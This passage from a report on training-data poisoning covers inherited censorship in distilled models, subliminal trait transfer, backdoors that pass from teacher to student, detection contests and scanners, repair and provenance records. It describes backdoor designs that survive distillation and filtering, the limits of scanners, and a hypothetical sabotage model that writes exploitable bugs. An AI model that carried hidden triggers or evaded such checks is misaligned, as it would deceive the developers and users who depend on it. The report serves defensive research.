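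Other developers then train on NVIDIA's data. *EngGPT2* (2026) presents its model as "sovereign", but the training data includes an NVIDIA collection in which Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote questions and solutions in math, science, code and logic. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) uses the math portion of the same collection, repeated five times, for 4.1% of its training tokens. The developers evidently call these models sovereign because they control the training, not because the data is free of text from foreign models. According to *EngGPT2*, NVIDIA's terms require anyone who distributes a model trained on the collection to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licenses.

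These documents prove that developers use Chinese teachers, but not that they need them. In November 2026 two US House committees reported that American companies had yet to offer a downloadable model with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility as Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. But that model is in daily use, whereas a developer that has finished generating a dataset no longer needs the teacher and could make the next dataset with a different one.

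### Refusals and official positions

The simplest way for a teacher model to influence a student model is through the explicit content of the text it generates. If a developer asks a Chinese model about Taiwan and trains a student model on the reply, the student learns to give that reply.

*R1dacted* (2025) measured how often models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 repeat its censorship. It used 10,030 English prompts that R1 refused or answered with stock phrases favorable to China, but that three American models did not flag as unsafe. The same prompts were given to six smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. The smaller models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts.

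Almost none of R1's political censorship carried over to the models distilled from it, probably because DeepSeek had selected the training examples to teach reasoning and few of them concerned politics. Most of the refusals that did appear were about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the researchers think some censored answers may have slipped into the 800,000 examples.

In one experiment, researchers added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and used it to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Ten such answers made the model censor its responses to 82% of new questions about Taiwan, or 98.5% when all ten used the same short refusal. Thirty made it censor 95.5%. The model also began to censor other subjects that are sensitive in China. Its math and science scores hardly changed, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the difference. Qwen is itself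 a Chinese model, which may have made the behavior easier to learn.

Distilled models do sometimes censor their answers, but the larger count suggests that this is rare, at least in English. Other accounts give the impression that these models inherit much more of R1's censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, states that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) prints an example in which one of the six students refused to say which foreign laboratories might help establish when COVID-19 began to spread.

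A developer could try to remove refusals before training, since most use familiar wording. Evasive answers are harder to remove because a filter that searches for apologies would miss them. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that when users ask Chinese models for political help in Chinese, a substantial share of the answers send the user to official channels or offer heavily qualified assistance instead of refusing or fully helping.

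### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it:

1. The researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
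2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often names cats far more than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in a Qwen model.

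In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer unless teacher and student started from the same base model. They offered a mathematical explanation: if two models have the same initial weights, a small training step toward the teacher's output on any subject also tends to move the student's other behavior toward the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. For example, OLMo chose cats 1.7% of the time after training on numbers from a Qwen model that favored cats, compared with 1.5% before.

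Tang and colleagues have since weakened the condition. They trained thousands of small student models, most with 160 million parameters, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how often a student became more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than every control did, and the median increase in probability among those students.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
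|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes in one family | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the last row is well above chance, so the effect does not require a shared base model, though it is far larger with one.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a method called LoRA that takes less compute, and not when they trained all of the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one case, a student named wolves 50% of the time with the instructions used in training but 13% without instructions, close to the 9% before training. They consider subliminal learning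 too fragile to be a dependable channel. However, Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights of a much smaller model. On-policy distillation also transferred preferences more consistently than lists of numbers did, and it needed less training.

In the small Pythia models, much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained.

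Ordinary prose seems to carry traits between model families more easily. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) summarizes a study by Draganov and colleagues in which biased teacher models wrote concise answers to unrelated questions. The answers still transferred the bias between models such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT after the researchers filtered out every explicit mention of its subject. Jürß and Liò found that the answers were not entirely neutral. When GPT-4.1 had a bias toward the United Kingdom, its answers as a whole were closest in character to words like "telly" and "bloke", though any single answer could look innocent.

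A developer that trains a Qwen model on the same model's output comes closest to the conditions in which subliminal learning is strong, while a company that trains a Llama model on Qwen's math solutions is much less exposed. In these experiments, researchers also deliberately gave the teacher a strong preference, usually for an animal, and trained the student almost entirely on that teacher's output. The results are far from showing that a political allegiance would survive in a model trained on many teachers' output.

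### Poison that has to pass through a second model

An attacker might poison a teacher model to reach the student models trained on its answers. This works only if the teacher reproduces the poison in those answers, which it usually does not.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned 2% of the examples used to fine-tune Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. The goals included making a model praise Donald Trump and planting triggers that made it refuse requests. Many of these attacks worked almost every time on the poisoned model. But when the team created synthetic data by asking that model ordinary questions, the poison appeared in 1.1% of the answers for one standard attack and in less than 0.5% for each of the others.

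The explanation is that hardly any questions concern the poisoned subject, only 0.00% to 0.24% of those in the datasets they checked. Poisoning the teacher more heavily would not help, since the attacker does not choose the questions.

Liang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data strongly resists the standard attacks. That is convincing for rare triggers, which ordinary questions almost never contain, but less convincing for subjects people ask about. 0.24% of a million prompts is 2,400, and *R1dacted* changed a model's behavior on Taiwan with only 30 censored answers. The comparison is rough because those 30 were a much larger share of a much smaller dataset, but a low percentage may not be reassuring in a large dataset.

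The team also designed an attack to spread from teacher models to students trained on their answers. It raised the share of contaminated answers to as much as 88%, and the students became about as compromised as their teachers. But many versions of the attack worked less well on the teacher, and a teacher that keeps inserting the same message into unrelated answers should be easier to notice.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that most earlier backdoors do not pass from a teacher model to students trained on its text, because the triggers rarely appear in that text. They then designed a backdoor that does pass, so standard backdoors are a poor guide to what a capable attacker could do.

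Some apparent inheritance is ordinary poisoning. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families a backdoor that produced a fixed refusal in response to a trigger. They used these teachers to train smaller students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. They also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers and the fixed refusal wherever the trigger appeared.

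When the trigger always appeared in the same position, 150 poisoned examples were enough to make the Llama and Gemma students refuse 87% to 93% of the time without a teacher. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, needed the teacher. It refused 95% of the time after full distillation and about 10% without a teacher. When the trigger's position varied, the backdoor transferred less effectively. The Qwen student did not acquire it at all. The Gemma student refused 79% of prompts with the trigger, but it also became more likely to refuse prompts containing other strings of the same length.

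An attacker in this experiment must control the teacher and get the trigger into some of the developer's prompts. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) considers a similar attacker for the method in which the teacher only scores the student's text. That attacker writes no malicious answers and does not control how the developer trains, but still needs the trigger to appear in a very small part of the data. Rewriting is different because the poison is already in the document. In the test by Graf and colleagues, about two thirds of planted claims survived rewriting.

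### What evaluations of Chinese models have found

The most detailed official evaluation comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in 2025. One set of questions tested whether the models repeated misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. A developer who generates data in English would therefore pick up fewer of these claims than one who works in Chinese.

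CAISI also tested whether hidden instructions could divert a model from its user's task. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow such instructions. That is a serious weakness in a model that acts on a company's behalf. But CAISI tested DeepSeek's own models, not models trained on their output, and a model trained only on DeepSeek's math solutions might not share the weakness.

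Those results are now more than a year old. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained that CAISI no longer publishes results on how Chinese models manipulate their output. CAISI's July evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. This finding is a reason to worry about how people use the model, but it is not evidence about the data the model would produce.

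An advisory that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in September 2026 is mainly about Chinese companies distilling American models. It is not evidence that Chinese models corrupt the models trained on their output. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

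If the accusation is right, some of what an American developer learns from Qwen originally came from American models. The Chinese companies would also be vulnerable to poisoning, since an American lab that recognized their accounts could send them corrupted answers. China rejects the charge. When the White House made a similar claim in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

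The other document is the November 2026 House report. The heading of its fifth finding states that Chinese models' behavior and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The same is true in principle of any model with a backdoor, including an American one, so the statement is not by itself evidence of a hidden flaw. The committees mostly examined companies that run Chinese models in their products. Airbnb, for instance, uses customized Qwen models on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts.

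Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor did not immediately comment. Chinese industry experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, called the lawmakers’ inquiry politically motivated and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

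### Law, bias and sabotage

The developers of Chinese models have to obey Chinese law, which explains most of the models' documented political behavior. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* points to the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 rules on online content, which require companies to filter content and penalize those that do not. Even the House Select Committee on the CCP, which accuses DeepSeek of covertly manipulating its answers, says DeepSeek does so "as required by Chinese law".

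The law does not fully determine what a model censors. DeepSeek's V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13% of the prompts in *R1dacted*. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 censors. Still, one company released both models under the same laws, and they behave quite differently, so developers must have some discretion. Foreign developers can also, to some extent, choose a teacher model that censors less.

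Bias can also arise without the teacher model's developer choosing it. Waight and colleagues showed that Chinese state text is common in web corpora, and American models trained on those corpora also give more favorable answers about China's government when prompted in Chinese. Replacing a Chinese teacher with an American one would reduce this bias but not remove it.

Sabotage would differ from both because the law would not require it and users would not easily find it. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, imagine a coding model that writes exploitable bugs only when it recognizes American software. Nobody appears to have publicly shown that a Chinese developer has built this behavior into a model.

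Code would be the most useful part to examine. A dataset like NVIDIA's has little room for political slant because it is almost entirely math and programming, but nearly 9 million of its examples came from a single Qwen coding model. Developers can run code to check that it works, but that often won't reveal a security flaw.

If a developer downloads a teacher model and runs it privately, as Heron's developer does, the teacher's maker cannot see the prompts or change the answers while it runs, and researchers can examine the same weights for years afterward. A company that provides the teacher as an online service can do both. It could give one customer different answers from everyone else, and nobody outside the company would have a copy of the model to check them against.

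## Whether poisoned data can be found

A developer who suspects poisoning can examine the training data or the finished model. Training corpora are so large that people can read only a tiny part of one.

### Reading a sample

Suppose *k* of the *N* documents in a corpus are poisoned, and someone reads *m* documents picked at random. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is about

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*m*

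The part in parentheses is the chance that a single document is clean, and raising it to the power *m* gives the chance that all *m* documents are clean. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, reading 100,000 gives a 22% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance would require reading about 1.2 million documents, which would take roughly ten years of full-time work at a minute each. With the same 250 poisoned documents in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, which has about 3.15 billion web documents, reading 100,000 gives a chance below 1%.

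Reading a random sample of pages works better against large campaigns. If a crawl of 2.1 billion pages contained 40,000 from a propaganda network, a random sample of 100,000 pages would include at least one of them about 85% of the time.

Readers also have to recognize the poison. Most would notice a page that turns into gibberish, but few would suspect one written to favor Airbus over Boeing. If they notice only one poisoned document in ten, the effective *k* is 25 rather than 250, and the 22% falls to 2.5%.

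### What filters catch

Software can read every document, so even a mediocre detector can do better than sampling. In the corpus of 100 million, a detector that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones. Checking them all by hand would take about as long as reading the random sample, but the reader would see 225 poisoned documents instead of probably none. The developer could also delete everything the detector flagged and lose only a thousandth of the clean data.

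Filtering works only if poison looks different from clean text. Odd strings do, because they have high perplexity, meaning they are hard for a language model to predict. Fluent falsehoods may look more normal than real pages. Zhang and colleagues measured a median perplexity of 31 for deliberately false text from the protest tool Poison Fountain, and 42 for ordinary pages in FineWeb. They also checked Poison Fountain's code samples by hand and found that a published filter barely reduced the share with errors, from 66.5% to 65.2%. When they ran three published sets of poisoned data and clean versions of the same data through filters, the shares of poisoned and clean data that passed never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

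A filter that checked facts would be more useful, but current models are unreliable at finding factual errors. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the instructions that human annotators had used to find errors in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators agreed with each other at 0.92, while the models agreed with them at 0.16 to 0.57.

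Natural-looking poison can go unnoticed even in smaller datasets, which are easier to read in full. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a math dataset, then tried three anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge. Most setups found none of the 100. Someone who read 100 random examples from that mixture would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, so the main difficulty was recognizing it.

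An anomaly detector needs something to compare a document with. Gibberish is unusual next to almost any text, whereas a false claim about a drug stands out only when compared with accurate information or seen alongside 500 other pages that make the same claim in the same month. Looking for such clusters might expose a campaign that no single page would reveal. However, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poison that survived 11 defenses applied to the data, including a filter that used exact knowledge of how the poison was made, although audits of the trained model sometimes detected it. The main experiments used datasets made up entirely of poisoned examples, which few real attackers could arrange.

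### The TrojAI contests

IARPA's TrojAI program examined finished models instead. Its final report (Reese et al., January 2026) describes a series of contests run with NIST. For each contest, the evaluators prepared a mixture of clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted software that estimated how likely each model was to have a backdoor, and the evaluators ran it on models the teams had never seen. The contests began with image classifiers in 2020 and later covered text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, from 2024, large language models.

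The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and needs similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computing, but it was arguably the program's most successful method, especially as models grew.

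In the 2024 language model contest, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. But every backdoor in that contest linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response and worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5.

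The test covered only twelve models, and in an earlier contest on question answering, weaker backdoors typically lowered the scores by less than 0.05. The result still matters because an attacker who gets many tries does not need a reliable backdoor.

Techniques that worked on images also often failed on text, and many detectors were very sensitive to ordinary training choices such as the learning rate. Clean models caused false alarms when they had learned "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts that behave much like planted triggers. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, at least on the main test data.

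Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This is hard to reconcile with four perfect scores unless the contest was much easier than real detection, which it probably was. A real trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and the program did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters. The report recommends that organizations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use. It also recommends several layers of protection, including careful data selection, checks on a model's origin, input filters and monitoring while the model runs.

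### Scanning language models

Microsoft researchers have since built a scanner that does not need to know the trigger or the planted behavior. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poison. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, trigger included.
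2. It picks out strings that recur in this text.
3. It ranks the strings by how they affect the model internally. A trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and become unusually certain about what to write.
4. It adds the top ten strings to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change drastically.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The team also ran two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on many of the same models. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detected.

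| Backdoored model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The rivals did worse here than in their own papers, which is a reason to expect Microsoft's scanner to do worse on other people's models too. Its lack of false alarms on 13 clean models is also less impressive than it looks, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still get that result about 5% of the time. False alarms matter a great deal when scanning a public collection where backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for every real case. Microsoft's scanner partly makes up for this by outputting a suspected trigger,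 which a person can then test.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that a false-alarm rate measured on one training recipe may not hold for another. Its detector, which examines weights, raised few false alarms on clean models that had all been trained with the same recipe. In a different test run, it flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run.

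Microsoft's scanner has more trouble with backdoors whose output has no fixed wording. It found five of six that made a model write insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer cannot use it on a model available only as an online service. The team also planted all its backdoors by fine-tuning. A model might not memorize 250 documents scattered through pretraining nearly as well as it memorizes fine-tuning data, so the results are weak evidence that the scanner would find poison from the open web.

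Triggers based on meaning are a further problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote unprompted was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a known harmful behavior, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

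Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender has to know which behavior to look for. Models are full of harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", so a search for every such rule would never end. They trained a few hundred backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters and assumed that the defender knew the attacker's goal. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, and two others never did. The searches kept finding other strings that also made the models misbehave, because crude poisoning had weakened the models' safeguards generally. A defender could therefore easily tell that something was wrong with these models but would have trouble identifying the problem.

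Bullwinkel and colleagues make fewer assumptions, but in their last step they must still define what counts as a suspicious change. They used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. A scanner with only those two measures could miss a backdoor that made a model subtly favor one country's position.

A defender can also try to detect the trigger when it appears in a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activity to distinguish triggered from ordinary prompts. It scored above 0.99, on the same scale as TrojAI's scores, without having seen the trigger. Similar classifiers that TrojAI's evaluators trained on examples with the trigger averaged 0.998 when the planted response came right after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Such a classifier could stop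 a harmful action, but only if the defender is running it during the attack.

### A defense with a guarantee

Voting among models limits the damage from poisoned data even if nobody finds it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), a fixed formula assigns each training example to one of many slices. A separate model trains on each slice, and the models vote on every answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the method can guarantee a limit on the damage because each poisoned example can affect only a limited number of votes.

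Suppose 900 models judge whether an email is safe, and 700 say yes and 200 say no, a lead of 500. A planted example enters one slice, so it can change at most one vote. Moving that vote from "yes" to "no" shrinks the lead by two:

examples the answer can withstand = lead ÷ 2 = 250

At exactly 250 the vote is tied, so the original winner stands only if the rules break ties in its favor. The same limit applies to altered examples that stay in their slices, but an example that moves to another slice counts twice because it affects both. On a simple dataset of handwritten digits, at least half of the test images could withstand more than 500 added or deleted examples, and on another image dataset the figure was 20.

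Splitting the training data among 900 models and taking a majority vote is impractical for a large language model. The largest model in the 250-document experiment trained on 260 billion tokens. Divided among 900 models, that is about 290 million tokens each. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model of only 14 million parameters, which can barely write a coherent paragraph. Every question would also have to go through all 900 models, and they would rarely write the same answer, so there would be no majority.

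The guarantee also depends on poison being a small part of the data, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, and a propaganda network with tens of thousands of articles would reach every slice. Voting might be more useful for the small classifiers that developers use to choose which web pages to keep, since these have simple outputs and take little compute to train.

### Repairing a model

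More training on clean data is the simplest repair and sometimes works, but some of the backdoors that Hubinger's team planted survived it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reviews that work and concludes that such training is "not a dependable sanitization procedure". Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior sometimes made things worse by teaching models to recognize the exact trigger more reliably. Inputs that only resembled the trigger then stopped activating the backdoor, so the models looked repaired.

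More targeted repairs try to remove the backdoor itself. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features did suppress the switch. Finding the features that detect a trigger is therefore not enough to disable the backdoor.

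*Backdoor Collapse*, by Lin, Yu and colleagues, proposes a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants known backdoors in the suspect model, which causes the unknown one to cluster with them in the model's internal representations. Further training then teaches the model to respond normally. The method presumably depends on the hidden backdoor resembling the planted ones, so an unusual one could survive.

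TrojAI's final contests tested repairs by comparing how much they weakened a backdoor with how much they reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Two methods showed promise, but Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Hershkovitz describes unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular data, as immature and costly.

Retraining from scratch on the same corpus would probably reintroduce the backdoor, so the developer has to leave out the poisoned documents. If the evidence points to one contractor or website, the developer can drop everything from that source without identifying each bad example. This isn't practical when the evidence shows only that the documents came from the web.

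A developer who knows the trigger can easily check whether a repair worked. If 300 varied prompts containing the trigger produce no harmful response, the true rate of harmful responses to such prompts is probably below 1%. The test should include altered versions of the trigger, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. When nobody knows the trigger, passing ordinary tests is little evidence that the repair worked, because the model would have passed them before the repair. Repairs for belief manipulation are easier to check because there is no trigger to find, and the developer can compare the repaired model's answers with those of a clean model.

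### Who put it there

A poisoned document may come with a web address and a date, but these rarely identify who wrote it. For example, the owner of a page that carries Poison Fountain's output may have written none of it. The service also generates new text for every request, so investigators cannot trace it by searching for copies. Zhang and colleagues had to use crawl records to match the tarpit page in FineWeb to a Common Crawl capture made at the same second, and they could do this only because they already knew which address to look for.

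Finding a backdoor in a model reveals little about its origin. The weights do not record which document taught the model a behavior, and some backdoors, called natural trojans, arise in training without anyone planting them. When an agent does something harmful, the cause could be a backdoor, false records in its stored memory or an instruction on a web page it had just read. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that all of these can leave the same trace in the agent's logs. The person who uses a backdoor may also have discovered or obtained a trigger that someone else planted, so catching a Russian hacker with a trigger would not prove that Russia poisoned the data.

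Motive is a weak guide to who poisoned the data. Many governments, criminals and pranksters could want a model to fail, and a claim that flatters Beijing could come from an official, a patriotic volunteer or someone who wants to embarrass China. Hershkovitz also lists corporate competitors and insiders as plausible attackers, and describes the forensic methods for telling attackers apart as immature.

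Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the model, such as payments, server logs, domain ownership or intercepted orders. Signed records of who handled each file could narrow the search. In annotation, the vendor knows which account produced each label. But if an official gave the order in person, the vendor's records would show only the worker who carried it out.

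## Proposals to record and verify where data came from

Records of who made and handled each file can help after an attack, and they can also help prevent one, because a developer can refuse data whose history has a gap. Several tools can keep such records, and each proves something different, but none can prove that the data is true.

Suppose two bad items reach the London company that trains Heron. One is a local news site's false report that a dam is about to fail. The other is a comparison from the annotation firm in Kenya in which a dishonest worker marked the worse of two answers as better.

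### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code, usually 64 characters long, that software computes from a file. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If Common Crawl lists a hash when it saves the dam article, Heron's developer can later confirm that it has the same copy. This check would reveal later changes to the archived copy, but it would not catch the false claim in the article, which was there before Common Crawl saved it. The worker's comparison would also pass, because the developer's copy matches what the firm sent.

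A hash can show that data matches its source, but it cannot detect changes made before publication. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) points out this limit in supply chain guidance that it revised in March 2026 with seven partner agencies, including the NSA.

Hashes of even a very large training set take up relatively little space. Each hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for the 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3 would fill about 100 gigabytes. A developer can also hash them in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole collection. Someone who has that final hash needs only about 32 others to check that a particular document is in the collection.

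Legitimate changes to files are a bigger problem for hash checks. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and New Zealand, advises people who download a dataset to discard anything that fails a hash check. Carlini and colleagues found that this also discards many images that websites have merely resized.

A digital signature shows who signed a file and whether the file has changed since. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that code. The NSA and its partners want the original version of a dataset to be signed, and everyone who later revises it to sign the revision.

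Websites rarely sign their articles. Common Crawl could sign its copy of the dam article, but that would only confirm that it had received the article. Signatures are more useful for the comparison. If every worker signed each label with a key that the firm's managers did not have, the customer would notice if a manager changed labels afterward. The firm could still invent workers and sign for them, and the dishonest worker's signature would still be genuine. But if someone discovers the bad label, they can use its signature to find everything else that worker produced.

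An append-only log shows the order in which things happened. Each entry's hash covers the new information and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Changing an old entry in the log changes every hash after it, so anyone who kept a recent hash can detect the change. The log is much more trustworthy if an outsider keeps one, because otherwise whoever runs the log could rewrite all of it without being caught.

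A log might show that the dam article appeared three days after the news site changed hands, a good reason to examine it more closely. For the comparison, the log would show when the worker chose an answer and that nobody edited the choice afterward. But if the log showed no irregularities, both items would pass.

The NSA and its partners recommend checking the signed database before every training run and stopping the run if the check fails. They also recommend storing each permanently altered item as a new entry, but concede that developers may need to delete old material. A log of only hashes makes deletion easier, because the developer can delete a text containing personal information and leave its hash in place.

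### Lists of ingredients

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. Software companies use them so that when someone finds a flaw in a shared component, customers can quickly learn which products contain it. The current official list of what a software bill should include is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners.

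The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a longer list for AI in May 2026, a year after outlining the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ten of its 50 items concern datasets, including a hash, a license and the sensitivity of the contents. The item on provenance covers which organizations contributed data and how they collected, cleaned and labeled it. For synthetic data, it also covers the method that produced the text.

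Heron's bill of materials would probably list the dam article only as part of a Common Crawl archive of some two billion pages. It might name the Kenyan firm, but not the worker. Neither entry would look suspicious. The bill becomes useful if investigators later find that the firm's managers altered labels, because every customer with a bill can then check whether its model used those labels.

How much a bill shows about foreign suppliers depends on how far back it traces the data. *Driving AI Transparency*, a June 2026 memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes the direct supplier as one of the easier things to record automatically (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026). But in the Chinese order, the direct supplier was the lead contractor, and middlemen resold the work three times before it reached the students who wrote the answers. The Australian Cyber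 Security Centre wants organizations to identify subcontractors too, which would have been much harder in that case.

The G7's list has no item for country of origin. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that officials consider adding one, but warn that datasets often combine sources from many countries, so naming a single country may be impossible. Even data from a single supplier may need separate entries for where it is stored, who made it and which country's law applies.

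Friedman, who led the US government's work on software bills of materials, and Leiserson also criticize the G7's approach. The G7 calls its items "minimum elements" but says they are not mandatory, so a buyer cannot assume a supplier will provide them all. Some, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could give very different answers. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, added to the confusion by calling the list "minimum requirements" in a short notice, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

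The greatest obstacle is that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson therefore expect information about the data's origin to be missing for the most widely used models. They want the bill to mark each gap as unknown, which would at least let customers compare suppliers by how much they leave out.

They also describe a compromise in which developers keep detailed records private and answer specific questions, such as whether a model used data from a certain vendor. This would protect most secrets and still let a customer respond to a newly discovered attack. But the customer would have to trust the developer's answer, and would have little recourse except a lawsuit if it turned out to be false.

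### Checking the list against the model

A developer could also list clean datasets and secretly train on others. Proof-of-training-data schemes are meant to let an outsider check that a model came from the data its developer declared.

The most direct way to check what data a model was trained on is to train it again. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends "reproducible builds", in which a developer releases a model's components with instructions, and users build the model themselves and check that it matches. For a large language model, everyone who wanted to check would have to pay for a full training run, and the developer would have to hand over all of the data.

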